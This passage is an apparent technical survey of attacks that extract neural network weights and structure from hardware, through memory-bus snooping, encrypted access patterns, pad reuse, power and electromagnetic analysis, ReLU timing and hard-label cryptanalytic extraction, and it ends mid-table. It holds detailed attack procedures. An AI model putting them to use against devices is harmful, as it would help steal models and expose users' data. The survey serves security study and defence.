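A chip writes neuron outputs to external memory when its own buffer is too small for them. This rarely happens in a fully connected layer that processes one input at a time. A layer of 2,048 neurons with 8-bit outputs produces 2 KB of data, and even a small accelerator's 480 KB buffer can hold 240 times that much. Convolutional layers produce much more. One with 64 output maps of 224 by 224 values produces 3.2 MB. Some designs also routinely write outputs to external memory, as Potluri and Aysu assume Eyeriss does.

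A fully connected layer has far more weights than outputs. A layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 neurons has about 4.2 million weights, so the small accelerator would have to fetch them from external memory in pieces. Without encryption, an observer with a probe on the memory bus (the wires between the chip and memory) could copy the weights as they were transferred.

Attacks on memory have usually taken this direct route. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) describes a cold-boot attack on a commercial edge accelerator. DRAM keeps its contents briefly after losing power, and for longer when cold. The attackers cooled the memory of the processor that controls the accelerator and read it out through an abnormal start-up sequence. They knew the system's format for storing networks, corrected the bits that had changed, and reconstructed a working network.

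Potluri and Koushanfar also describe Hermes, an attack that recovers a network's structure and weights from traffic on PCIe, the connection between a computer and its graphics card. A program normally copies its data to the card, runs the computation there and copies the results back, so the outputs of hidden layers would usually stay in the card's memory, where someone who only monitors PCIe can't see them.

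If a designer encrypts the weights but not the neuron outputs, an observer who reads the outputs on the bus could set up the linear equations from the previous section and solve for the weights. This is a real risk for schemes that save time by encrypting only part of the data.

Keeping the outputs on the chip avoids sending them over the bus, but it requires a larger buffer, which takes up chip area. Designers can also put the memory in the same package as the processor, as with the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on some GPUs. Lee and colleagues note that this prevents bus snooping, and that some security analyses trust such memory as much as the chip itself.

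On-chip memory is harder to reach, but researchers have read it in general-purpose processors by exploiting its separate power supply, which can preserve the contents while the rest of the chip is off. Lee and colleagues think the same method might work on accelerators. A well-equipped attacker can also open the package and place fine probes on the chip's internal wires.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

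Even when memory contents are encrypted, an observer can usually see the address and time of each access and whether it was a read or a write. Lee and colleagues explain how this exposes a network's structure. During inference, the chip reads weights without writing them, but it writes each layer's outputs and later reads them as the next layer's inputs. A read from an address that the chip has just written therefore marks the start of a new layer, and the amount of data shows the layer's size.

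Suppose a chip runs a 784-512-10 network with 8-bit values and writes every layer's outputs to memory. Ignoring biases, the observer sees the chip read 784 bytes of input and 401,408 bytes of weights, then write 512 bytes. Dividing 401,408 by 784 confirms that the first layer has 512 neurons. For the second layer, the chip reads the 512 bytes back along with 5,120 bytes of weights, which gives 10 neurons. The observer learns the structure that the scan-chain attacks assume is known, but not the values of any outputs or weights.

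Hua and co-workers recovered both the structure and the parameters of an encrypted convolutional network from its memory accesses, in an attack that Mohammadi and colleagues describe as targeting custom accelerator hardware. Recovering weights this way requires an additional leak, such as compressed writes whose length depends on the number of zeros.

*Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) targets only the network's structure. It covers four convolutional networks with 5 to 28 layers, on simulated accelerators and on a small FPGA board. On the board, the accelerator itself sent out the snooped information over a serial link, which is much easier than tapping the memory bus of a finished product.

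### Encryption that repeats itself

Deterministic encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so an observer can see when a value recurs at an address but can't read it. AES, the standard cipher, encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, each of which can hold sixteen 8-bit neuron outputs. If the observer changes the network's input and a block's ciphertext stays the same, none of its sixteen outputs has changed. A block of silent ReLU neurons, whose outputs are all zero, would stand out because its ciphertext would recur for many inputs.

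An observer might also be able to test guesses about a layer's outputs if the chip stores its input at an address that it later reuses for those outputs. The observer can submit a guess as the input, note the ciphertext, and compare it with the ciphertext that appears when the layer finishes. Guessing all sixteen values is infeasible because there are 2^128 combinations. But if the observer knows that fifteen of the neurons output zero, only 255 positive values remain for the last one.

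Most proposals for secure accelerators avoid this with counter mode. Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeDA*, write it as

C = P ⊕ AES(address, version)

P is the data, C is the ciphertext, and ⊕ (XOR) compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The chip encrypts the address and a version number using AES with its secret key, then XORs the result, called a pad, with P to produce C. XORing C with the same pad restores P. The version number increases with each write, so the same neuron output has a different ciphertext each time it is written.

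The protection fails if a pad repeats. AES produces only 16 bytes of pad at a time, and accelerators often move blocks of 64 bytes, so a designer might use one pad for all four parts of a block. For example, with 4-bit parts and the pad 1011, a part that contains 0000 becomes 1011, and one that contains 0110 becomes 1101. If 1011 occurs most often, the observer can guess that it stands for zero. If so, the pad is also 1011, and the observer can recover the other part by computing 1101 ⊕ 1011 = 0110.

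ReLU outputs contain many zeros, but a real 16-byte part is zero only if all sixteen neighbouring outputs in it are zero. If each neuron independently output zero half the time, this would happen once in 65,536 cases. If each did so 90% of the time, it would happen in 18% of cases. The attack is therefore a threat mainly in layers where few neurons are active. Xuan and colleagues describe the attack but measured only the overhead of their defence, not its resistance to attack.

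Their defence generates four pads from one by XORing it with different round keys, which AES derives from the main key anyway. This saves hardware but seems risky when the observer can choose queries. Any two pads in a block differ by the XOR of two round keys, which is the same in every block encrypted with the same key. An observer who knows the contents of one block, such as a query that the chip has stored, can calculate these differences and cancel them in all other blocks, so that each effectively has a single shared pad again.

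### Integrity checks and their cost

An attacker who can write to memory may be able to make the chip reuse a pad. If the version numbers are stored in unprotected external memory, the attacker can restore an old one, and the chip will encrypt its next neuron outputs with a pad it has already used. XORing the old and new ciphertexts cancels the pad, which reveals the new outputs if the old block held a query that the attacker chose.

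Integrity checks prevent this. The chip calculates a short code from each block's data, address and version number, together with a secret key. It stores the code with the block and checks it at every read. An attacker could still put back an old block with its old code and version number, so many designs add a tree of further codes that covers all the version numbers and keep its root on the chip.

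The codes and version numbers increase memory traffic. Xuan and colleagues simulated 13 networks on a server accelerator modelled on Google's first TPU and on an edge accelerator modelled on a Samsung phone chip. They compared their design with one based on SGX, Intel's technology for protected memory areas, and with MGX, an accelerator design that computes the version numbers on the chip. The table gives the average slowdown relative to a chip without protection.

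| Scheme | Data per integrity code | Slowdown, server | Slowdown, edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX-based | 64 bytes | 22.04% | 21.10% |
| SGX-based | 512 bytes | 8.49% | 5.84% |
| MGX | 64 bytes | 10.93% | 10.95% |
| MGX | 512 bytes | 4.28% | 2.90% |
| SeDA | chosen for each layer | under 1% | negligible |

An accelerator can calculate version numbers itself because it accesses memory in a fixed order and can count how often it has written each layer's outputs. It then doesn't need to store them or a tree outside the chip, which roughly halves the slowdown. Most of the remaining overhead comes from the codes, since an 8-byte code for every 64 bytes of data increases traffic by 12.5%. SeDA combines the codes of all the blocks in a layer into one, so it adds only 0.12% to the traffic on the server chip and 0.03% on the edge chip.

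Encryption also takes up chip area. One earlier design uses four AES circuits in parallel to keep up with 64-byte blocks, which is a considerable burden for a small edge chip. These schemes protect only data that leaves the chip. Xuan and colleagues assume that nobody can observe the chip's internal state, so an attacker could still read unencrypted outputs through a working scan chain.

General-purpose protection can add much more overhead. Potluri and Koushanfar report that a network runs about ten times slower when all of it is inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, and about twice as slow when only part of it is protected. Attestation adds far less overhead because it only verifies that a device or network is genuine. DeepAttest, for example, checks a watermark in the network before letting it run and reduces performance by 1.3%. It can keep an unauthorised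 network off the hardware, but it doesn't hide neuron outputs or weights from someone who reads the memory.

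## Inferring partial sums from power and electromagnetic traces

The current a chip draws depends slightly on the numbers in its registers, and neither encrypting the memory nor closing the test port hides it. An observer can't read a partial sum from a recording of this current, but they can guess a weight, calculate the partial sums it would produce for known inputs, and check whether the recording fits. If one guess fits clearly better than all the others, it is probably correct, and the observer can then use it to calculate the actual partial sums.

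### How a number changes the current

On a chip, a bit is a voltage on a wire, high for 1 and low for 0. To change a 0 to a 1, the circuit moves charge from the power supply onto the wire. When the bit returns to 0, the charge drains away. A bit that keeps its value needs almost no current. The chip therefore draws more current in a clock cycle when many bits change, and the moving charge creates a changing magnetic field that a small probe near the chip can pick up.

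The observer needs a leakage model, which is an assumed rule linking a value in the chip to the measured signal. Qaiss and colleagues define the two usual models for the partial sum, which they write as

zᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ·xᵢ + zᵢ, with z₀ = 0

This is the same running total as before, with the weights numbered from 0. In the Hamming weight model, the signal is proportional to HW(zᵢ₊₁), the number of ones in the new partial sum. In the Hamming distance model, it is proportional to HW(zᵢ ⊕ zᵢ₊₁), the number of bits that change when the new partial sum replaces the old one, where ⊕ is XOR.

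For the input (2, 2), neuron B's register goes from 0 to −2 and then to 6. Chips usually store signed integers in two's complement, which represents −n in 8 bits as 256 − n, so −2 is 11111110 and 6 is 00000110. The Hamming weight model predicts a signal of 7 and then 2, while the Hamming distance model predicts 7 and then 5, because five bits differ between −2 and 6.

The Hamming weight and Hamming distance models agree at the first step because the register starts at zero. On many microcontrollers they agree at every step, because the chip sets every wire of the data bus to 0 before each instruction, so loading a value changes exactly as many wires as the value has ones (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, *CSI Neural Network*, 2018). On FPGAs and dedicated chips, a register usually overwrites one value directly with the next, so Hamming distance tends to be the better model.

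Both models assume that every bit contributes equally to the signal, although some wires are longer than others. The models are still useful because their predictions only have to rise and fall with the signal.

### Testing guesses against traces

The standard procedure is correlation power analysis (CPA), which researchers originally developed to find the keys of cryptographic chips. The observer gives the network many known inputs and records a trace for each. They then list the candidates for one weight, for example all 256 values of an 8-bit integer. For every candidate and every input, they calculate the partial sum and use the leakage model to predict the signal. Finally, they calculate how well each candidate's predictions match the measurements:

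r = Σ(hₙ − h̄)(tₙ − t̄) / √(Σ(hₙ − h̄)² · Σ(tₙ − t̄)²)

Here hₙ is the predicted leakage for trace n, tₙ is the measured signal at one moment in that trace, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages over all traces. r is Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 or −1 if the points (hₙ, tₙ) lie exactly on a straight line and close to 0 if there is no linear relation. The observer doesn't need to know how much current one bit draws, because multiplying all the measurements by a positive number or adding a constant leaves r unchanged.

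A trace contains thousands of measurements, and the observer may not know which were taken during the operation. They therefore calculate r for each candidate at every moment and keep the candidate with the largest absolute value, because the sign depends on the measuring equipment. On the research board used in *Guess My Weight*, for instance, the signal fell as the number of ones rose.

Suppose an observer gives neuron A five different values as its first input and measures the signal, in arbitrary units, when the register stores the first product. The columns on the right show how many ones the partial sum would contain for each candidate weight.

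| First input | Measured signal | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 | Weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 14 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 21 | 22 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Correlation | | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.98 |

Despite some noise, the measurements fit the true weight, 3, far better than 4 or 5, but they fit 6 just as well as 3.

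In practice, the noise is much stronger and five traces are nowhere near enough. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the exploitable signal divided by the variance of everything else in the trace. If the leakage model is right and the rest is unrelated noise, the correct candidate has a correlation of

r = 1 / √(1 + 1/SNR)

This correlation is 0.71 for an SNR of 1 and only 0.10 for an SNR of 0.01. With N traces, a wrong candidate whose predictions are unrelated to the signal typically reaches about 1/√N by chance, which is 0.1 for 100 traces and 0.03 for 1,000. At low SNR, the observer therefore needs about ten times as many traces if the ratio falls to a tenth.

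### Candidates that predict the same signal

More traces would not help the observer choose between 3 and 6. Doubling a binary number shifts its bits one place left and adds a 0 at the end, so the number of ones stays the same. Since 6x is twice 3x, both candidates predict the same number of ones for every positive input, as long as the product fits in the register. The Hamming distance doesn't help at this step either, because the register starts at zero and the distance therefore equals the number of ones.

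The next addition distinguishes candidate first weights such as 3 and 6. With the input (1, 2) and the true second weight, −2, a first weight of 3 takes the register from 3 to 3 − 4 = −1, or from 00000011 to 11111111, which flips six bits. A first weight of 6 takes it from 6 to 2, or from 00000110 to 00000010, which flips only one. The difference is larger in a 32-bit register, with 30 flips against one, because a change of sign also flips all the leading bits.

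Horváth and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty of attacking weighted sums. Because the operation is linear, several candidates can lead to the same predicted power consumption. Modeling how the partial sum changes can give better results than modeling its value alone.

The observer doesn't know the second weight yet, so they have to test both weights together. For 8-bit weights, this means checking 65,536 pairs instead of 256 single candidates, which is still easy for a computer. *Kraken* (2026), which describes an attack on GPUs, recommends using the first two weights and their partial sums together because the correlation for the first weight alone may not be robust.

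Different pairs can also predict the same signals for some inputs. The pair (6, −4) doubles every partial sum of the true pair (3, −2), and both predict the same two signals for the input (2, 1). Their predictions differ only when a partial sum changes sign. For the input (1, 2), the doubled pair takes the register from 6 to −2, which flips five bits instead of the true pair's six. An observer who can choose the inputs should therefore include many that make the partial sum cross zero.

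### From one weight to the next layer

Once the observer knows a neuron's first weights, they can calculate the partial sum up to that point for every input, so the next guess involves only one unknown weight. A neuron with 784 inputs and 8-bit weights therefore requires 784 × 256, or about 200,000, candidate tests, rather than the 256^784 needed to test every combination of weights.

After recovering the last weight, the observer can look for the bias by testing guesses about the final addition. They then apply the nonlinear function to get the neuron's output for every input. Once they have done this for all the neurons in a layer, they know the inputs to the next layer and can repeat the process there. If the traces cover the whole inference, the observer can reuse them for every layer, as Batina and colleagues did.

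To use this procedure, the observer must know the inputs, the number format and the order in which the chip adds the products, and must know or work out the size of each layer, but doesn't need the network's final output. Earlier guesses must also be right, because a wrong weight makes all later partial sums of that neuron wrong, and such errors can spread through a deep network.

### The first attacks on microcontrollers

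Batina and colleagues described their 2018 work as the first to reverse engineer neural networks using practical side-channel measurements on embedded hardware. A year later, they published an extended version, *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019), which also covered convolutional networks. They tested two commercial microcontrollers: the ATmega328P, a simple 8-bit chip that gives unusually clean measurements, and a 32-bit chip with an ARM Cortex-M3 core on an Arduino Due board. They opened the chip package and held an electromagnetic probe close to the circuit. They wrote the networks in C and trained the weights beforehand.

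The weights were 32-bit floating-point numbers, each with a sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale, and 23 fraction (or mantissa) bits that give its digits. The 8-bit chip stores the product of an input and a weight as four bytes. Each byte leaks separately, so Batina and colleagues could attack them one at a time.

Testing all 2^32 possible weights would have taken too long, so one experiment covered only an assumed range of −5 to 5 in steps of 0.01, using 1,000 traces for each weight. Several candidates had similar correlations on the fraction bits alone, but the sign and exponent narrowed the list to one. Another experiment searched for just the first seven fraction bits, which leaves 128 possibilities. For a true weight of 0.89, this gave 0.890625, the closest value that seven fraction bits can represent. The recovered bits differ from the first seven fraction bits of the true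 weight because the attack rounded the weight instead of truncating it.

On the Cortex-M3, they recovered a weight of 2.453 in the same way. The SNR was lower, and they needed about twice as many measurements.

Batina and colleagues did not assume that the attacker knows the network's structure. In the traces from the 8-bit chip, they could distinguish the multiplications from the nonlinear function by eye and count the neurons. They identified the type of nonlinear function by how long it took. ReLU took about 6 microseconds and softmax, often used in the last layer, took about 800. Sigmoid and tanh both averaged a little under 190, but their times varied differently with the input.

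The boundaries between layers were harder to see. To find them, Batina and colleagues ran the weight attack twice on the same neuron. In one run they assumed that the neuron received the network's input, and in the other that it received the outputs of neurons they had already recovered. The wrong assumption gives a lower correlation.

They argue that the attack can handle any number of layers because the effort grows only in proportion to the network's size. This accounts for the number of calculations but not for errors in the recovered weights. The network whose layout they recovered on the Cortex-M3 had three hidden layers of 6, 5 and 5 neurons. They also attacked trained image classifiers, and Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) summarise the results in *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters*. The copy of a fully connected network for handwritten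 digits had an average weight error of 0.0025, and its accuracy differed from the original's by 0.01%. For a convolutional network with 8-bit weights, the accuracy difference was 0.36%. These are good functional copies, but Joud and colleagues point out that the method does not deal with biases and that most of the weight recovery was done on the 8-bit chip.

Someone who has the weights can also reverse the method to find an unknown input. A single trace contains many multiplications of each input value by known weights, one for each neuron in the first layer. Batina and colleagues needed about 20 multiplications to recover an input value reliably.

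### Signs, biases and successive layers

Joud and colleagues wanted to recover the exact weights, not just a copy that performs well, and used a more powerful chip. Their STM32H7 development board has a Cortex-M7 core with a floating-point unit, a circuit that does a whole floating-point operation in one step. They left the chip package closed and ran the core at 25 MHz. They assumed the attacker knows the architecture and has a second, identical device to find out when each operation takes place.

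Their method starts with at most 65,536 candidates, which differ only in the exponent and the first eight fraction bits, and discards those outside the range expected for a weight. It keeps the candidates with the highest correlations and searches a much smaller interval around each, now using all 32 bits. Three such refinements were enough. For a weight of 0.793281, the error was about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size.

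Joud and colleagues reached this precision for the weight with 3,000 traces, but each trace was an average of 50 recordings, so the chip ran the multiplication 150,000 times.

They then moved from single multiplications to a neuron with four inputs, testing guesses about the running sum as described above. All four weights had errors below 4 × 10⁻⁷.

The signs of weights are harder to recover after the first layer because ReLU outputs are never negative. Floating-point numbers have a separate sign bit, so candidate weights of 0.5 and −0.5 differ only in that bit. If all the inputs are positive, their products also differ only in that bit. The predicted leakages then differ by a constant 1, which doesn't affect the correlation.

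Joud and colleagues solve this by following the size of the running sum. A product that moves the sum further from zero has the same sign as the sum so far, and one that moves it towards zero has the opposite sign. This gives the sign of each weight relative to the first one, and the ReLU output then shows which of the two remaining possibilities is right. In a simulation of 5,000 neurons with little noise, the method found the correct sign for 91.6% of the weights, but got every sign right for only 78.8% of the neurons. On the real chip, it correctly recovered four weights, one of them negative, from 5,000 averaged traces. It also worked on a layer with five neurons and 20 weights of both signs, although this layer received inputs of both signs, which makes the task easier.

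The largest network Joud and colleagues measured had five layers and 64 weights, and they recovered every weight with a maximum error of about 7 × 10⁻⁶. This shows that the procedure can continue from layer to layer on a real chip, but the network was unusually easy to attack. They had made it up for the test, with positive weights, positive inputs and no biases, so none of its neurons could output zero and the attack didn't have to determine the signs of the weights.

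Recovering biases was the least successful part. Joud and colleagues tested it only in simulation, and found 35.8% of biases to within 0.001, compared with 96.8% of weights. These figures include only cases where the sign was right. Biases were probably harder to recover because floating-point addition drops the last digits of a small number when adding it to a much larger one. The simulated inputs covered a very wide range, so the weighted sum was often so large that the bias barely changed it. Smaller inputs should help, and integer addition doesn't have this problem unless it overflows. Some programs start the running sum at the bias instead of at zero, so the first partial sum already includes an unknown bias and the observer can't begin with the weights.

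### Learning the leakage on a practice device

CPA relies on an assumed leakage model, but an attacker with a device of the same type can instead measure how it leaks. In a profiled attack, they load known weights onto their own device, record many traces, and use them to interpret traces from the target.

*Guess My Weight* describes such an attack on a ChipWhisperer-Lite, a board made for side-channel experiments, with a Cortex-M4 core running at 7.37 MHz. The network had seven inputs and layers of 5, 4 and 3 neurons. To build the profile, the researchers recorded 50,000 traces and randomized all the network's weights after every 100 traces. The other weights therefore acted as noise, and the profile did not depend on one particular network.

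They picked the five moments in the trace at which the signal followed the first product most closely. They then grouped the traces by the number of ones in that product and averaged the signal at those moments for each group. These averages, together with the size and pattern of the noise, form the templates. The averages changed almost linearly with the number of ones, which is good evidence for the Hamming weight model on this chip. However, the noise was two to three times as large as the difference between the averages of neighboring groups, so a single trace gives little information about the number of ones.

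To score a candidate weight w, the attack adds up the evidence from all the traces:

L(w) = Σ log p(tₙ | cₙ(w))

Here tₙ is the measured signal at the five moments in trace n, and cₙ(w) is the number of ones in the product that the candidate predicts. The probability p comes from the template for that number of ones. The best candidate has the highest total.

The target was the network's first weight, 1.43, and the search had three stages. It began with 40,001 candidates between −2 and 2, in steps of 0.0001, and used only the first 17 bits of the product, because a nearly correct weight gets most of these bits right while the product's last bits are effectively random. It then refined the six best candidates to steps of 0.000001, using 23 bits. Finally, it tested 22,550 exact 32-bit values related to the best of these.

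Many of these values were not close in size to the best candidate. Doubling or halving a floating-point number changes only its exponent, so candidates that differ by a power of two have the same fraction bits, and so do their products with the same input. This is the floating-point version of the confusion between 3 and 6. The six candidates left after the first stage were the true weight, its half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth, and −1.43. Exponents usually contain different numbers of ones, so these candidates can be separated with enough traces. In one sequence of traces, the true weight ranked above all its immediate numerical neighbours after seven traces, but a value 256 times smaller ranked above it until trace 446.

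Other selections of traces gave faster results. Over 100 repetitions, the attack found the weight correct to the last bit in 64% of cases with 38 traces, 88% with 73, and 99% with 171. It always succeeded with 263 or more.

All these repetitions drew on the same 5,000 traces of the same weight, so the percentages don't show how well the attack would work for other values. The trace counts also leave out the 50,000 profiling traces, although an attacker could use the same profile for many targets. More importantly, the researchers used the same board for profiling and for the attack. A real attacker would have to profile one device and attack another, and the chips and the position of the equipment would differ slightly. *Guess My Weight* leaves this problem, and all the deeper layers, for future work.

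### Why sequential software is the easiest target

All these measurements come from processors that carry out one multiplication at a time, so each partial sum appears at its own point in the trace. While the processor updates neuron A's sum, neuron B's weights don't contribute to the signal.

The observer can also use the timing of the leakage to work out which neuron a weight belongs to. Because the neurons in a layer share their inputs, a search over the whole layer finds several weights with high correlations. Joud and colleagues could assign these weights to neurons because the program computed the neurons in a known order and each weight leaked at a different time. In an accelerator that sends one input to all its processing elements at once, these signals would overlap.

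Software can also expose the same value more than once. The chip in *Guess My Weight* had a floating-point unit, but the program used a library routine that builds each multiplication from many integer instructions. The product left several peaks in the first 250 clock cycles. Joud and colleagues used the floating-point unit but turned off compiler optimisation so that the program wrote every result to memory, and these writes were one source of leakage. An optimised program might keep the running sum in a register, giving the observer fewer chances to detect it.

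The researchers also controlled the code, and in both studies a trigger signal marked the relevant part of the program, which made the traces easy to line up. The owner of a finished product would have to find the same moments without a trigger. The pattern of operations was visible in traces from the 8-bit chip that Batina and colleagues used, but Joud and colleagues found that the operations were hardly recognisable by eye on the Cortex-M7, even though the chip still ran them one after another.

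## Learning only whether a neuron is active

Correlation power analysis tracks a neuron's running sum through every addition. An attacker can instead observe only whether the neuron outputs zero or a positive value. One such bit contains almost no information about the weights, but an attacker who chooses the inputs can search for the exact point at which the bit changes.

### What a switching point gives away

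A ReLU neuron switches where its pre-activation is zero. For neuron A, with weights (3, −2) and bias 1, this happens along the line

3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 = 0

With more than two inputs, the line becomes a hyperplane, its equivalent in higher dimensions. The attacker doesn't know the weights but can find a point on the line by bisection. With x₂ = 2, neuron A is inactive at x₁ = 0 and active at x₁ = 3. It is still active at the midpoint, 1.5, so it switches somewhere between 0 and 1.5. It is inactive at 0.75, so the range is now 0.75 to 1.5. Each query halves the interval, and 20 queries narrow it to a width of about three millionths.

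The search converges on x₁ = 1. Repeating it with x₂ = 3 gives x₁ = 5/3. The pre-activation is zero at both points:

w₁ + 2w₂ + b = 0

(5/3)w₁ + 3w₂ + b = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₂/w₁ = −2/3, and substituting this into the first gives b/w₁ = 1/3. A neuron with d inputs has d such ratios, so the attacker needs d independent switching points. Each point requires its own search, whereas an attacker who can read exact outputs needs only d + 1 queries in total.

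The attacker still doesn't know the scale of the weights, because a doubled version of neuron A, with weights (6, −4) and bias 2, switches at the same line. The attacker can set w₁ to 1. The copy of A then outputs a third of the original value, and solving for neuron C with these outputs gives a weight on A three times as large.

The sign matters more. A neuron with the weights (−3, 2) and the bias −1 also changes state at this line, but it is active on the opposite side. For the input (2, 2), it outputs 0 where neuron A outputs 3, and changing the next layer's weight on it can't correct that. An attacker who can recognise the active state needs only one observation to determine the sign. If they can see only that the state has changed, the sign remains unknown.

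### Timing a branch

A neuron's activation state is easiest to observe when a program branches on the sign of the pre-activation and the two branches take different amounts of time. In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) measured this on two commercial microcontrollers, an ATmega328P and a Cortex-M0+, and on a custom research chip with a RISC-V core. On the ATmega328P, a floating-point ReLU took fewer clock cycles for positive inputs than for negative ones. They read the ReLU's duration directly from a trace of the supply current. This method, called simple power analysis, does not require statistical analysis of thousands of traces.

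They assumed that the network accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 255, as an image classifier might. They set all inputs but one to 0, raised the remaining one step by step and noted when the timing changed, which happens near −b/w. In one example, the neuron had a bias of −50.9, and inputs with weights of 0.260 and 0.295 switched it when they reached 196 and 173. An input can't switch the neuron alone if its weight has the same sign as the bias or is too small. To recover these weights, the researchers used a second input, whose weight they already knew, to move the sum closer to zero.

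When inputs are whole numbers, an attacker can locate the switching point only to the nearest unit, so the ratios are imprecise. For floating-point weights, Maji and colleagues therefore used the switching points only to find the sign and the power of two. They found the leading digits from another leak, the varying time that multiplications take in software. On a two-layer network for handwritten digits, they recovered every weight and bias with an error below 1%, apart from the unknown scale.

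With small integers, the switching points alone were enough to recover the parameters, including their scale. Another neuron had 4-bit weights and a bias of 108. For its weights of −1, −3, −6, −7 and −8, it switched at input values of 108, 36, 18, 16 and 14, and no other bias in the permitted range fits all five. Doubling every parameter would give a weight of −16, which doesn't fit into 4 bits. Some neurons need additional input combinations to leave only one solution, but Maji and colleagues recovered an integer version of the digit network exactly. A coarse number format therefore helps this attacker, although it makes exact neuron outputs less informative.

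These measurements relied on a trigger signal that marked the start and end of the computation, and on a processor that performs one operation at a time. Maji and colleagues expect isolating the duration of a single ReLU to be very difficult on an FPGA or a dedicated accelerator.

### Skipped multiplications and shortened writes

Often more than half of a layer's ReLU outputs are zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a partial sum, so an accelerator can skip the multiplication and avoid fetching the weight. Maji and colleagues showed that skipping zeros reveals sparse inputs. Timing alone separated the zero pixels of handwritten digits from the others well enough to make the digits recognisable. A deeper layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the same timing would reveal which neurons in the previous layer were active.

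Chips can also save memory traffic by leaving out zeros when they write a layer's outputs. A typical compressed format has a map with one bit per neuron and a list of the non-zero values. An observer can read which neurons are active from the map if it is unencrypted, and can still estimate how many are active from the length of the write if it is encrypted.

Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018), in *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-Channel Information Leaks*, used this to obtain information about the weights. Their attacker chooses the inputs and, for this part of the attack, only needs to see the writes. Maji and colleagues later used timing to search for an input at which an output crosses zero, which closely resembles this method.

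The length of a write doesn't identify the neuron that switched. Suppose the example network writes the outputs of A and B in compressed form, and the attacker raises x₁ from 0 while x₂ stays at 2. At first only B is active. A also becomes active at x₁ = 1, and B becomes inactive at x₁ = 5. The number of stored values goes from one to two and back to one, so the attacker learns the two switching points but not which neuron each belongs to. If one neuron became active exactly where another became inactive, the length wouldn't change. A chip that transfers data in 64-byte blocks would also hide many individual switches.

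Input-dependent memory accesses can also expose the user's data. In *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns*, Wu, Tiwari and colleagues (2021) studied convolutional networks that skip unnecessary or unimportant calculations for each input. They could infer a network's output from its sequence of memory accesses, so someone observing those accesses on a medical device might learn a diagnosis without knowing any weights.

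### Finding the same points from the final output

Switching points also change the slope of the network's final output, which an attacker can observe without touching the chip. Suppose neuron C is the last neuron in the example and has no ReLU, so the network outputs 2A − B + 1, where A and B are the two neurons' outputs. With x₂ = 2, this output rises by 1 per unit of x₁ until x₁ = 1, by 7 between 1 and 5, and by 6 after that, so its slope changes at the two points where A and B switch.

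Black-box cryptanalytic extraction searches for these changes of slope. It is called cryptanalytic because neural networks, like ciphers, alternate linear and nonlinear steps that depend on secret numbers. The 2020 attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, to which the scan-chain attack was compared, is of this type. It needs double-precision outputs because it calculates slopes from tiny differences. It also has to collect many switching points and work out which ones belong to the same neuron.

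Recovering the signs took the most computation, since the 2020 attack tried all 2^m combinations for a layer with m neurons, or more than four billion for 32 neurons. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and co-workers replaced the exhaustive search with inputs designed to affect particular neurons, and recovered the signs in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each.

Many products return only a label, such as "dog" or "cat", so the attacker can't measure slopes. They can still trace the boundary between two labels, which is flat except where a neuron switches, and may bend there. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) used these bends to attack a network with about 1,000 hidden neurons in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. By their analysis, the number of queries and the computing time grow polynomially with the network's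 size, far more slowly than 2^m.

Two later papers by Ito, Miura and Todo qualify this result. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) considers neurons that are almost always active. The attack can't continue past such a neuron until it has recovered the neuron's weights, and finding an input that switches the neuron becomes exponentially harder with depth. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) points out that the 2024 experiments on trained networks read the networks' internal states to determine the signs, so they were not complete black-box attacks.

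Ito and colleagues then carried out an entire attack using only labels. A neuron's weights affect the direction of the label boundary only on the side where the neuron is active, so they determined each neuron's sign by comparing the boundary's direction on both sides of each bend with the recovered weights. In a test on noise-free data from a network with five layers of 128 neurons, this method used 50 bends per neuron and gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons. The earlier method was correct for 337 with the same bends.

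Potluri and Koushanfar's complete attack copied networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on small images. It collected 400,000 bends for each six-layer network. The copies gave the same label as the originals for over 98% of 100,000 test inputs, but these inputs were random noise, so agreement on real images could differ. The copied networks were also very narrow, with only 16 neurons per layer. Potluri and Koushanfar describe black-box attacks as usually limited to two or three layers, which is no longer accurate.

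### Combining the two approaches

Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, use electromagnetic measurements to find the switching points, then solve for the weights as cryptanalytic attacks do. They released a preprint in 2024 and published the paper in 2026. Their attacker knows the architecture and can record traces, but sees only the network's output labels and has no second device to practise on. They targeted an STM32F767ZI development board with a Cortex-M7 core. It ran networks in 32-bit floating point using X-Cube-AI, the chip manufacturer's software for running neural networks.

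X-Cube-AI uses a constant-time ReLU, which Maji and colleagues had proposed as a defence against timing attacks. For an 8-bit pre-activation z, it is

output = NOT(z >> 7) AND z

The shift copies the sign bit into all eight positions, and NOT inverts the result to form a mask. Neuron A's pre-activations for the inputs (2, 2) and (1, 3) show the steps:

| Step | Input (2, 2) | Input (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
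| Pre-activation | 3 = 00000011 | −2 = 11111110 |
| Shifted | 00000000 | 11111111 |
| Mask | 11111111 | 00000000 |
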